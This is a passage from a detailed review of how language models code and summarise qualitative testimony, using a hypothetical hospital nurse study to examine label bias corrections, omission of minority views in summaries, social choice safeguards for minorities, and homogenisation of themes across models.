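The correction removes the false difference. A real sample would rarely contain exactly 3 and 12 missed cases, so the corrected difference between these two groups of 500 has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The model's codes still help despite their bias, because the margin would be about eleven points if the team used only the 200 hand-coded interviews.

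Egami and colleagues proved that, in large samples, the correction removes the bias however bad the model's labels are, as long as the sampling probabilities are known and none is zero. In one of their simulations, which used uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. In a test on misinformation, a model labelled 78% of texts correctly, but the share estimated from its labels was off by nine percentage points. With 100 expert labels, the correction removed nearly all of that bias.

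A team that corrects its counts will miss more real differences. Baumann and colleagues found that the corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. In the hospital example, a margin of six points would hide a true difference of four points. Baumann and colleagues also found that using 100 human labels and no model kept false positives to around 10%, and often gave the best protection against them. For a team that mainly wants to avoid reporting a difference that isn't there, hand-coding a modest random sample may be enough.

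### What the correction cannot reach

Small groups are the hardest to correct for. Suppose the project also includes 40 nurses who spoke through an interpreter. Twelve of them (30%) voice the value, but the model finds only seven (17.5%). If the team hand-codes one interview in five, its sample contains eight of these nurses, and each missed case among the eight adds 12.5 points to the estimate. The estimate stays at 17.5% if the sample contains none of the five missed nurses, which happens about three times in ten. It rises to 30% if the sample contains one and to 42.5% if it contains two.

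The team can remedy this by having people code all 40. Egami and colleagues' method allows different sampling rates for different groups, and at 100% its formula returns the human code. But the team has to know which groups to check. If it recorded nurses' first language but not whether they work nights, it can't tell whether the model misses more of what night staff say.

The method also corrects only codes that somebody has defined. If *screen before patient* is not in the codebook, neither the model nor the human coder records it, so the formula has nothing to adjust. Human coders who look for new themes as they read the sample might notice the worry and add a code for it, but they could easily miss it if only a few nurses in a thousand mention it.

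Finally, the correction fixes the totals but not the coding of individual interviews. In the second group, the human coders read the interviews of 12 of the 60 nurses whom the model had missed. The corrected count includes the other 48, but nobody has found what they said, so a value specification that relies on quotations will still draw mostly on the first group.

### Whether people misread other groups too

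Supporters of coding with models can reply that human coders also understand some speakers better than others. A coder who has never worked with foreign-trained nurses might well miss the point of the story about the teacher's hand. Ashwin and colleagues could not have detected such errors, because they treated the sociologists' codes as correct.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) develops this reply for tasks that require predicting how members of a group would judge a text. It separates two sources of error: a wrong picture of who belongs to the group and distorted reasoning from that picture. An older person guessing how young people hear the word "slay" may, for instance, rely too much on the few he knows. According to the paper, the two errors should reinforce each other when people judge a group they don't belong to, while a model's errors may combine less strongly and tend to be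 more stable and easier to change.

That is a reasonable case for testing models against outsiders as well as experts, but it doesn't show that models and outsiders make the same mistakes. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) cites work on hate speech by Giorgi and colleagues, which found that models' biases across social groups differ in structure from those of human annotators. So a team can't assume that a model's errors will resemble the disagreements among its human coders. Several coders with different backgrounds may also catch some of each other's misreadings, whereas a single model will tend to repeat its own throughout the project.

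The reply is strongest against the statistical correction. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to mistakes in the expert labels. If the hospital team's human coders also miss the story about the teacher's hand, Y is 0 wherever Q is 0, and the corrected figure for the second group stays at 18%. The team would then report the false difference with more confidence. It can reduce this risk by recruiting coders from both groups of nurses and having them code some of the same interviews independently. If the foreign-trained coders keep finding the value in interviews where the others do not, the team should work out what the interviewed nurses meant, if possible by asking them, before it corrects anything.

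## Whether minority and unusual opinions are left out of summaries

A model can interpret every interview correctly and still leave some nurses' views out of its summary. If 25 of the 1,000 nurses mention looking at the screen before the patient, and the summary has room for eight points, the model may leave out their concern and include charting, staffing and overnight alarms instead. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) uses the term inclusion bias for the systematic omission of some groups, and hallucination bias for content that a model invents or credits to the wrong group. An omitted view is harder to catch than an invented one because the summary contains no statement to check against the interviews.

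Supporters of using models know about the problem. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want models to do the work of facilitators who read and distil thousands of contributions, but they call preserving minority perspectives "a non-trivial demand". Any summary omits something, but it becomes unfair if the omissions fall mostly on people whose views are rare.

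### Scoring a summary against each person's opinion

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests this with the DeliberationBank dataset. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives or what they thought of tipping. The other five offered two sides, on topics such as tariffs, refugees and the use of real names online.

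Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, six people for each. Each person wrote their own opinion and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective (representativeness), how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it. They also compared it with a second summary.

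Rating every summary against every opinion would take far too many people, so the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on 80% of the human judgments. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Eighteen models then summarized samples of 10 to 300 opinions, and DeliberationJudge scored each summary against every opinion in its sample.

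The models' average scores were close together, from 0.550 for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. Scores rose with sample size up to about 100 opinions, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets. But after 100 answers about tipping, the next 200 may mostly repeat them, in which case a summary that covers the first 100 would also cover the rest. We can't tell from the average which explanation is right, because it would hardly fall if a model ignored a new idea from three people in 300.

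The prompt asked for "an overall summary of the comments" and did not mention minority views. The results therefore show what models do by default, and a team that asked for rare views might get a different summary.

### Feeling alone and being unusual

For two of the questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI had changed people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions per question and defined minority opinions in two ways.

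Under one definition, participants counted as the minority if they said they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who were unsure did not count.

The other definition relied on the text. A program converted each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings lay close together, and then calculated a local outlier factor (LOF) from each opinion's 20 nearest neighbours:

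LOF(x) = (average density around x's neighbours) / (density around x)

Density is roughly 1 divided by the average distance to the nearest neighbours. The full definition also stops very small distances from distorting the result. If an opinion lies 0.9 from its neighbours on average, and they lie 0.6 from theirs, the densities are about 1.11 and 1.67, and the LOF is the second divided by the first, or 1.5. A value well above 1 means the opinion is more isolated than those nearest to it.

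On tariffs, the program compared each opinion only with others on the same side, so an outlier was someone who shared a position with others but had an unusual reason for it. The researchers took the most unusual 10% in each stance group, which gave them 108 outliers. On AI, the program first sorted the opinions into eight topics.

One of these outliers wrote that tariffs were good for public discourse because they restarted conversations about race and ethnicity. Another used AI to help ferment kombucha. Neither felt that they were in a minority. A participant who wanted more data before judging the tariffs felt in the minority, although many others had written something similar. Someone who valued AI as a judgment-free place to talk about post-traumatic stress also felt in the minority.

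The two definitions picked out mostly different people, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.090 on tariffs and 0.096 on AI. The researchers report an "intersection rate" of 0.018 for tariffs. If this is the share of all 1,000 participants, 18 people were in both groups, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Feeling alone in an opinion is therefore a very weak predictor of writing something unusual.

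Both groups still scored lower on representativeness than everyone else. The last column below converts the gaps into points on the original five-point scale. The researchers rescaled that scale to match the comparison ratings, so one point on it equals 0.125 on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Who counted as the minority | Question | Gap, 0 to 1 scale | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who said their opinion differed from most | Tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
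| People who said their opinion differed from most | AI | about 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Outliers in the text | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Outliers in the text | AI | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Outliers in the text | All ten questions | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Randomly chosen people | Tariffs and AI | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

The random groups show that the gaps do not come merely from comparing a small group with a large one. Most of the gaps are still modest, around a quarter of a rating point. An average of that size could mean that summaries reflect every unusual opinion slightly less well, or that they reflect most of them perfectly well and omit a few. A value specification based on the summaries could still be adequate if every opinion were reflected slightly less well, but it would lack any request that the summaries omitted.

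Neither definition accounts for how much an opinion matters. Omitting the kombucha from a summary does a developer little harm, but omitting the person with post-traumatic stress might lead to a worse product. The LOF might not flag that person, because many others also described AI as a source of support.

### Whether the gap comes from the summaries

All the scores in the table come from DeliberationJudge, whose predictions match people's ratings only loosely. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was about 0.48 over the four ratings and 0.47 for representativeness. The best of the general-purpose models that the researchers tried as judges reached only about 0.20 without examples. Only one person rated each summary from the standpoint of each opinion, so we don't know how closely two people with the same opinion would have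 agreed.

A weak judge can still compare groups fairly unless its errors depend on the group, as the model's did with the two groups of nurses. DeliberationJudge could plausibly make such errors, because it may give low scores to wording that was rare in its training data. It was trained on 3,600 sets of ratings, few of which can have involved anything like tariffs and conversations about race. It could also make a real gap look smaller, because models trained to predict noisy ratings tend to keep their predictions near the average.

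Across the ten questions, the gap for outliers was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model. The researchers describe this consistency as a sign that the bias is universal. But a tiny model and GPT-5 leave nearly the same gap, so the cause may be something they share, such as the prompt, the limited length of a summary or the judge. An opinion far from all the others also tends to be far from any short summary of the whole group, whoever writes it.

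The study has no human-written summaries, which would have helped to show whether the gap comes from using language models. If experienced facilitators had summarized the same 300 opinions and left a gap of 0.036, nobody could attribute the gap to language models. Asking the 108 tariff outliers to rate the summaries would have been an even better check, because it would have removed the judge from the comparison.

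Using the same judge on a new subject is even riskier. On two questions outside the original ten, about phones in schools and flexible work, the correlation between its scores and people's ratings of representativeness fell to 0.20. The judge was trained on the tariff and AI questions, so this weakness does not directly affect the results in the table. But a hospital that ran the judge on interviews with its nurses could not simply trust the scores.

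Reports of the study are inconsistent about whether the order of the opinions matters. An earlier abstract listed bias from input order among the risks, and the later version still mentions it in its list of contributions. But in the later version's own test, GPT-5 Mini and a Qwen3 model summarized the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on each of the two questions, and an opinion's position had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented it. This is decent evidence for those two models and for short, separate comments. Order may matter more in a debate or a long interview. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* warns that a summary may under-represent speakers because of when they spoke, since models do not attend equally to every part of a long text. A team can test for this by shuffling the interviews and summarizing them again.

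### When participants can object to the summary

In DeliberationBank, the people who wrote the opinions had no chance to correct the summary. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) gave participants that chance in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They tested their system, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five.

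1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them.
3. The members rank the leading drafts, and the winner goes back to the group.
4. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements using the critiques, and the group votes again.

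Tessler and colleagues measured how much the statements reflected minority opinions. They used numerical representations of the texts to place every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement, then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement's position. On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

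Suppose the majority's opinions average +1 on this line and the minority's average −1. With a minority weight of 0.29, the first statement is at 0.71 − 0.29, or +0.42. With a weight of 0.36, the revised statement is at 0.64 − 0.36, or +0.28. The critiques moved the statement towards the minority but left it on the majority's side. Participants preferred the revised statement about two times in three, so the change does not seem to have reduced its support much.

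A position on a line doesn't capture the reasons for an opinion, though. Suppose four nurses want the sepsis alarm to show its result immediately, and a fifth wants to examine the patient first. A revised statement that staff should "use the alarm with appropriate caution" would move towards the fifth nurse's position but leave out her point that the examination should come before the result.

Tessler and colleagues also compared the machine with human writers, which DeliberationBank does not do. They trained participants as mediators, promised them a bonus for good work, and had them write statements for the same groups. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. Outside raters thought the machine's statements captured the majority's view better, but their ratings showed no statistically clear difference in whether the statements included the minority's view. The mediators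 could not revise their statements after critiques, so this comparison covers only first drafts. It suggests that at this small scale, a model trained for the task is about as likely as a non-professional mediator to include a minority's view.

These results do not contradict DeliberationBank, because the groups were much smaller. One dissenter in a group of five is 20% of the group, while the 25 nurses who worry about the screen are 2.5% of a thousand. Tessler and colleagues expect the method to work in principle for groups of hundreds, but they tested it only with groups of up to five. With a thousand nurses, a model would also have to condense a thousand critiques, so rare objections could disappear in the same way as rare opinions.

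Deliberation can also change the views a summary is supposed to record. Support for the majority position grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with disagreement, and support for the minority position grew in 20% to 26%. Researchers who want to know what people valued before the discussion should keep each person's first opinion as well as the final statement.

The same team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and again found high endorsement and less division within groups. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a review, describes this replication, but no independent team seems to have repeated the experiment with human participants. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports an automated test of a similar procedure, using a small open model and fewer than five opinions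 at a time. Its egalitarian score was meant to reward statements that suit even the participant they suit least. Choosing from 50 drafts gave almost the same score as generating only one (15.55 and 15.54, where lower is better), so more drafts don't help a minority much if the rule for choosing among them favours the majority.

The Habermas Machine also looks for agreement because its designers prompted it to. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that it could be prompted to look for areas of disagreement instead. That may suit a value specification better, since a developer needs to know that one nurse in five wants the result withheld, even if the whole group can accept a sentence about caution.

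### Finding the people a summary missed

The most direct remedy is to have a person or program check, for each participant, whether the summary includes what that person said. A reviewer then reads the testimony of anyone the summary seems to have missed. DeliberationBank's scoring method could do this check with little change, by listing the opinions with the lowest scores instead of averaging all the scores.

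Computing time would not be much of an obstacle. DeliberationJudge needs about 0.03 seconds for each opinion and most of the larger models need more than 8 seconds, so 5,000 short opinions would take two and a half minutes or about 11 hours. Long interviews are harder because DeliberationJudge was trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and an hour-long interview of 9,000 words would not fit. A single score for a whole interview would also be nearly useless. The nurse's interview would score well because the summary mentions charting, which she talked about at length. The check has to work point by point, so her interview must first be divided into points without losing the one about the screen.

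Because the judge is unreliable, a team should also check a random sample of the people whom the program considers covered.

Participants can check a summary more reliably, because each knows what she meant. The critique step in the Habermas Machine is such a check, and it increased the weight given to the minority. A full round took about 15 minutes per question, so 1,000 nurses would spend 250 hours on each one. Those with the least time are the most likely to skip the check, and they may be the people whose views the summary left out. To reduce this burden, *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. If such an agent also checked the summary, its user would save time, but the check would again depend on a model's interpretation of what she meant.

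Another remedy is a separate pass for outliers. After the main summary is finished, a program ranks the comments by how unusual they are, using the local outlier factor (LOF). A person then reads the top tenth and summarizes whatever seems important in a separate section, so that common topics don't take up the space for rare ones. For 1,000 short comments, this means reading about 100, which takes an afternoon. For 40,000 passages from long interviews, it means reading 4,000, and many will be unusual but irrelevant. The pass would also miss most people who feel alone in their opinion, since there was little overlap between them and the people whose comments were statistically unusual. A simple addition would be to end each interview by asking whether there is anything the speaker thinks others won't mention.

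A section for outliers can also give unusual opinions too much weight. A developer may remember one nurse's vivid remark longer than a dull one made by 400, so the section should include the number of people who raised each point, corrected for the model's recall where the team has measured it.

Linked quotations, like those in the clinical pipeline with permanent identifiers, help a reader check a summary's claims, but on their own they don't show who was left out. The team also has to trace the links from each participant's words to the summary and list everyone whose words support nothing in it. That list will still miss the one nurse who distrusts the sepsis alarm if the summary cites her only on charting. Linking rare views to their speakers can also compromise privacy, since colleagues on a ward of twelve may easily recognise her.

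### Guaranteeing minorities some influence

The remedies above work only if a reviewer notices an omission. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision, includes rules that give minorities some influence whether or not anyone notices them.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in the Habermas Machine. The system chooses among drafts with the Schulze method, a voting rule that lets even a slight majority override everyone else. The paper gives an example with 99 neutral drafts that voters regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If slightly more than half of the voters prefer the insulting draft, it wins. The weight of 0.36 is an average over many groups, so it guarantees nothing for a minority in any particular group.

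They propose choosing a statement from what social choice theorists call the proportional veto core. A group of participants T, out of n in total, can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough set of other statements S to it:

share of possible statements in S > 1 − |T| / n

Chooi and colleagues add a small tolerance to the right-hand side, because nobody can examine every possible statement. A group of 300 of the 1,000 nurses can block "Nurses should follow the alarm" if they agree that more than 70% of the possible statements are better. The 25 nurses who worry about the screen have to agree that more than 97.5% are better, so they can block only statements that all of them consider close to the worst. The rule protects a small group from statements it finds intolerable, but it does not get the group's own concern into the final text.

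It also depends on how a model generates the possible statements, because a group's power is measured against them. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that participants would have to find this source of statements broadly acceptable. They tested their method on synthetic data, in which ChatGPT supplied both the statements and the preferences of invented people. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements far from the veto core. Language models that wrote common-ground statements directly did well, but they did noticeably worse when they were not properly tuned to the population.

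Generative social choice produces a short list of statements, called a slate, rather than a single statement, so that different statements can represent different people. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues use a language model to predict, from what participants have written, how much each would agree with a new statement, and to write statements that a given set of participants should strongly support. An algorithm then builds a slate that meets a standard of proportional representation. This guarantee covers every possible statement, not just those the model produced. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) describes an application in which five statements represented the US population's views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

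A common standard is justified representation. When a slate of k statements summarizes the views of n participants, any group of at least n / k participants who all approve of the same statement must include someone who approves of a statement on the slate. For 1,000 nurses and five statements, the threshold is 200 people. The standard doesn't cover the 25 nurses who worry about the screen until the slate has 40 statements. Even then, the slate can leave out their worry if one of them approves of a statement on it about charting.

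*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) identifies another gap in the rule. On a slate of seven, two very popular opinions may satisfy it, leaving the algorithm free to fill the other five places without regard to proportion. Fish and colleagues introduced a stricter version, balanced justified representation, which assigns each opinion on the slate a roughly equal share of the participants, so that a few popular opinions can't satisfy the rule alone.

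Online platforms such as Polis and Remesh let participants vote on one another's statements. They keep participants' own wording because they select statements instead of paraphrasing them. But as Chooi and colleagues explain, both platforms give prominence to statements with high approval in every cluster of users. A concern that matters only to one small cluster will rank low, however strongly its members feel about it, and anyone looking for it has to check each cluster separately.

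The guarantees from generative social choice also rely on the model's predictions of which statements participants would approve. If the model predicts that the 25 nurses would approve a sentence about over-reliance, the algorithm will count them as represented. A team can check the predictions by showing the finished slate to a sample of participants, including as many as possible of those who raised rare points, and asking which statements they accept. If the team lengthens the slate to 40 statements so that small groups qualify, some statements will contradict each other, and the developer will still have to decide which ones the system should follow.

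## Whether varied testimony is reduced to the same few themes

A summary can include every nurse and still lose the differences between their concerns. Researchers call this loss of variety homogenization. Suppose the hospital team reports that 100 of its 1,000 nurses raised "concerns about over-reliance". Forty of them fear that their own skills will fade, 25 catch themselves looking at the screen before the patient, 20 object to taking the blame for the machine's errors, and 15 worry that newly qualified colleagues will never learn to judge for themselves. A check for omitted people would find no problem, because the heading fits all 100, but a developer would need a different remedy for each group.

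### How a codebook becomes broader

In earlier tests, GPT-4o chose broader labels than the charity's expert did, and the codebook from Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's model grew too broad. Models also tend to code what people state and miss what they imply. Literal codes can still preserve variety, though, and general codes lose more of it. *Screen before patient*, for example, is a very literal code, but it distinguishes the nurse from colleagues who complain about blame.

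A model that defaults to common codes will lose the rare ones first. *When LLMs fall short in Deductive Coding* (2025) reports that agreement often dropped to nearly zero on codes that were rare but important to the researchers' theory. Low agreement doesn't show whether the models gave those passages a more common code or no code. The paper also cites a study of students' scientific observations in which models handled rare codes fairly well, so rarity alone doesn't explain the failure.

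Merging narrows the codebook further, and some pipelines reward it. *LOGOS* (2025), which describes an automated system for building codebooks, scores them on five qualities, and Yi and colleagues use the same scores for their clinical pipeline. One of the five is parsimony:

parsimony = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of codes)

Suppose a codebook has three codes. *Screen before patient* and *fears losing her own judgment* have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to *wants relief from paperwork*. The average similarity is 0.4, so parsimony, which is one minus the average, is 0.6. If the program merges the first two codes into *concerns about skill*, and the similarity to the paperwork code stays at 0.2, parsimony rises to 0.8. It rises by the same amount whether the merge removes a duplicate or erases a real distinction.

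A second score, coverage, should reflect the loss, because a language model judges whether the codes capture every essential aspect of a passage. But with equal weights, a gain of 0.2 in parsimony offsets a loss of 0.2 in coverage, which is about two points on the judge's ten-point scale. *LOGOS* lets users give coverage more weight, and a team that codes testimony about values should do so.

### One label for a mixed answer

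It takes two codes to record the nurse's mixed feelings about charting. A pipeline that allows only one category per answer, as in part of Anthropic's coding of its interviews, codes her the same as a nurse who simply wants less paperwork.

Allowing several labels does not entirely solve the problem. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examined the probabilities that models assign to labels as they list them. On subjective tasks, the models tended to give low probability to all but one label at each step, and further training strengthened this tendency. A model can still add a second label at the next step, and in the test by Liu and colleagues, the stronger models assigned slightly more codes per message than people did. But a team that relies on label probabilities to find ambivalent speakers may see near certainty about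 *wants relief from paperwork* when another code fits almost as well.

### A consistency check that discards themes

A model may produce different themes each time it reads a transcript, so some researchers run it several times and keep the themes that recur. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (Jain, Suh and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to one interview with a therapist who combines art therapy with ketamine treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each analysed the transcript six times. A program treated two themes as the same if the cosine similarity of their descriptions exceeded 0.70, then kept the themes that appeared in at least three of a model's six runs. This left six themes for Gemini, five for GPT-4o and four for Claude.

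Jain and colleagues measured agreement among runs of the same model and report a kappa of 0.907 for Gemini, 0.853 for GPT-4o and 0.842 for Claude. They had no human coding of the interview for comparison, and they acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee accuracy.

Even as a measure of consistency, the kappa of 0.907 is hard to reconcile with the published themes. According to the paper, kappa compares each pair of runs on whether each theme was present or absent. Of Gemini's six themes, two appeared in five of the six runs, one in four, and the other three in only three. Six runs make 15 pairs. A theme found in five runs produces agreement in 10 of those pairs, and a theme found in three produces agreement in 6. Across the six themes, two runs therefore agreed half the time on average. Including themes that appeared in fewer than three runs could not raise this above two thirds. Kappa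 cannot exceed raw agreement, so the published figure must come from some other calculation.

The filter itself removes variety. If each run has an independent chance p of reporting a theme, the chance that the theme survives is

P(at least 3 of 6) = Σ C(6, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶⁻ᵏ, for k = 3 to 6

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of six.

| Chance that one run reports the theme | In at least one run | In at least three runs | In at least four runs |
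|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 66% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 26% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 2% | 0.1% |

Suppose a transcript contains ten subtle themes, each with a 0.3 chance of appearing in any one run. About nine of them will appear in at least one of the six runs, but only two or three will make the final list. An obvious theme with a 0.9 chance of appearing in each run will almost always make the list.

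Jain and colleagues use the filter because a theme that appears in only one run may be an invention. It may also be a subtle observation, and the number of runs doesn't show which it is. A person can often find out by checking the supporting quotation, so rare themes need review more than common ones do. Jain and colleagues likewise ask for more human judgment on themes found in three or four runs than on those found in five or six. But their default filter removes the rarest themes, found in only one or two runs, from the final list.

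One of GPT-4o's five themes was that the therapist offers art as an option and respects whether the client is ready for it. This is probably the clearest statement of a value on any of the three lists. Claude's list mentions the optional art only within a theme about the therapist's methods, and Gemini's leaves it out. GPT-4o's theme appeared in exactly three runs. For high-stakes research, Jain and colleagues suggest requiring a theme to appear in four runs out of six, which would have removed this one from GPT-4o's list too.

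### AI coders that debate

Human coders usually discuss their disagreements. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two AI coders, both running on GPT-4o mini, do the same. The coders worked on four existing datasets of learning dialogues, human-rights cases, interview answers about music, and medical abstracts. They marked each code as present, absent or undecidable, then debated their conflicts for up to three rounds. When they agreed, they wrote a rule for similar cases, and both later recoded the whole dataset with the new rules.

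The two coders agreed with a kappa above 0.85 on every code, but their F1 scores averaged only 0.68 and fell as low as 0.31. Kim and Mitchell suggest that agents with the same training can converge on similar answers and reinforce each other's biases.

Accuracy after the discussions was higher for codes that had provoked longer debates and for those where the coders settled a smaller share of their conflicts. Kim and Mitchell explain this by arguing that debating borderline cases clarifies what a code covers. But the evidence is a correlation over 20 codes, and accuracy was also higher where the coders had resolved fewer conflicts *correctly*, which would be odd if good arguments were responsible. These results support showing unresolved disagreements to a person, but they don't establish that making models argue for longer would improve the coding.

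The new rules carry a particular risk for testimony about values. If the coders agree to code one nurse's "my name on the chart" as *accountability*, they may do the same for every nurse who says something similar, including those who were frightened.

Giving the coders different personalities does not seem to help much. Borchers (2025) tested neutral, assertive and empathetic agents in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*. Mixing them delayed consensus in four of six models but brought no reliable gain in accuracy. In most conditions, a single agent did as well as the group or better.

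### Assigned perspectives

Some researchers ask a colleague with no stake in the project to challenge their coding, a practice they call peer debriefing. *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) automates this with one agent that codes the interviews and three others that each revise the result. The first reviser favours established theory, the second practical use, and the third the participants' own words. The paper gives three example codes for a remark that team members blame each other whenever they find a bug: *Absence of Psychological Safety*, *Need for Blame-Free Post-Mortem Process* and *Finger-Pointing When Bugs Are Found*.

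The table shows GPT-5's results on one of two research questions about 39 interviews with software professionals. "Distinct codes" is the share of the model's codes left after a program removes near-duplicates.

| | Human codes found | Model's codes that match a human code | Distinct codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coding | 71% | 24% | 26% |
| Revised with no perspective | 71% | 32% | 15% |
| Revised for theory | 82% | 44% | 14% |
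| Revised for practical use | 77% | 47% | 11% |
| Revised towards participants' words | 88% | 28% | 18% |

Every revision brought GPT-5's codes closer to the human ones but also made GPT-5's codes more alike. This happened even when the reviser had no assigned perspective, so revision itself seems to be part of the cause. The reviser that kept to participants' words lost the least variety and found more of the human codes than any other, which fits the earlier point that literal codes do less harm than general ones. The revisers with the three assigned perspectives merged 7% to 15% of the first codes but renamed about half, so much of the lost variety may come from new names that resemble each other.

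Changes for the other two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus, were smaller and mixed. On interviews with university instructors, the share of DeepSeek's codes that were distinct rose from 19% to 24% when it revised the codes for practical use.

The measure is also crude, because it may treat related but different codes as duplicates. Lin and colleagues rescaled cosine similarity before applying a threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to only 0.4 on the usual scale. They did not report the measure for the human codebook, so we cannot tell whether 11% is lower than a person would score. They also did not report how varied the three revised codebooks are when combined, which is where assigned perspectives would be most likely to add variety. Their finger-pointing example suggests that the perspectives mainly supply three sets of terms for the same observation. A team leader might find all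 three useful, but they do not record different views of what happened.

### Similar output from different models

Using several models can correct for one model's habits only if the models differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor about time. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto.

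Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of unrelated answers, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggested.

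Neither paper has a human baseline. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 80.5% of 750 metaphors compared time to a river, but people have used that comparison since antiquity. They tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that models had written most of them. Anyone who hires online annotators for a human coding baseline could have the same problem.

These results apply only partly to coding, because a transcript limits what a good code can be, whereas a request for a metaphor leaves the writer free to invent. If two models label the nurse's first sentence *wants relief from paperwork*, they are both right. Similar output is a concern when a passage supports several good readings and every model picks the same one, as might happen with "That's in God's hands".

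The test by Liu and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Their five models all missed the same 32% of the codes that people had assigned, compared with about 6% if their misses had been independent. Shared training need not explain the whole gap, since some passages may be hard for any coder and some of the human codes were probably wrong. Still, combining these models would recover far fewer codes than their separate scores suggest. However, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that capable models agreed with human coders about as well as human coders agreed with each other. On those tasks, at least, the models did not share a way of reading that set them apart from people.

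Rewording the prompt might help, but more varied wording can be mistaken for more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unusual metaphors, numerical measures of variety rose sharply and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of ideas, a count adjusted for how common each idea is, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could have been due to chance. A team that asks a model for unusual codes should check whether the new labels describe anything new.

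### Whether people flatten testimony less

Models can produce more codes than people do. In the Cincinnati focus group, GPT-4o produced nearly three times as many, and the reviewers accepted some of the extra ones as reasonable alternatives. The narrowing may come later, when a program groups codes into themes, though the two comparisons that suggest this are tiny. Jeldtoft and Yousef's small model ended with about half as many themes as their human analyst, and the experts in Choi's study who started from a model's topics ended with fewer than half as many as those who worked unaided.

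Disagreement with a model can also help researchers find coding mistakes and concepts missing from their codebook. In *Exploring the Human-LLM Synergy in Advancing Theory-driven Qualitative Analysis*, the researchers picked out messages where the model's code didn't match the human code under any of several prompts. They then discussed whether the person or the model had made a mistake. If the disagreement pointed to a concept that the codebook lacked, they recoded those messages.

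Supporters can also reply that every codebook loses detail from testimony, whoever writes it. A person who files 100 nurses' answers under *concerns about over-reliance* loses the same detail a model would. But different human teams may lose different details. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ortloff and others in which researchers from different institutions produced substantively different codebooks from the same data. If two teams divide the nurses' worries differently, someone who reads both reports can recover distinctions that one of them lost. Readers would have fewer chances to do this if every hospital used the same model.

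### Measuring which differences survive

Jeldtoft and Yousef had two experienced researchers rate how fully the codes captured each excerpt's meaning. The raters did not know who had coded each excerpt. This is a fair test of single passages, but it does not measure homogenization, which concerns the differences between passages. If all 100 nurses' answers were coded *Concerns about over-reliance*, the code might earn a decent rating on each answer and still erase every difference among them.

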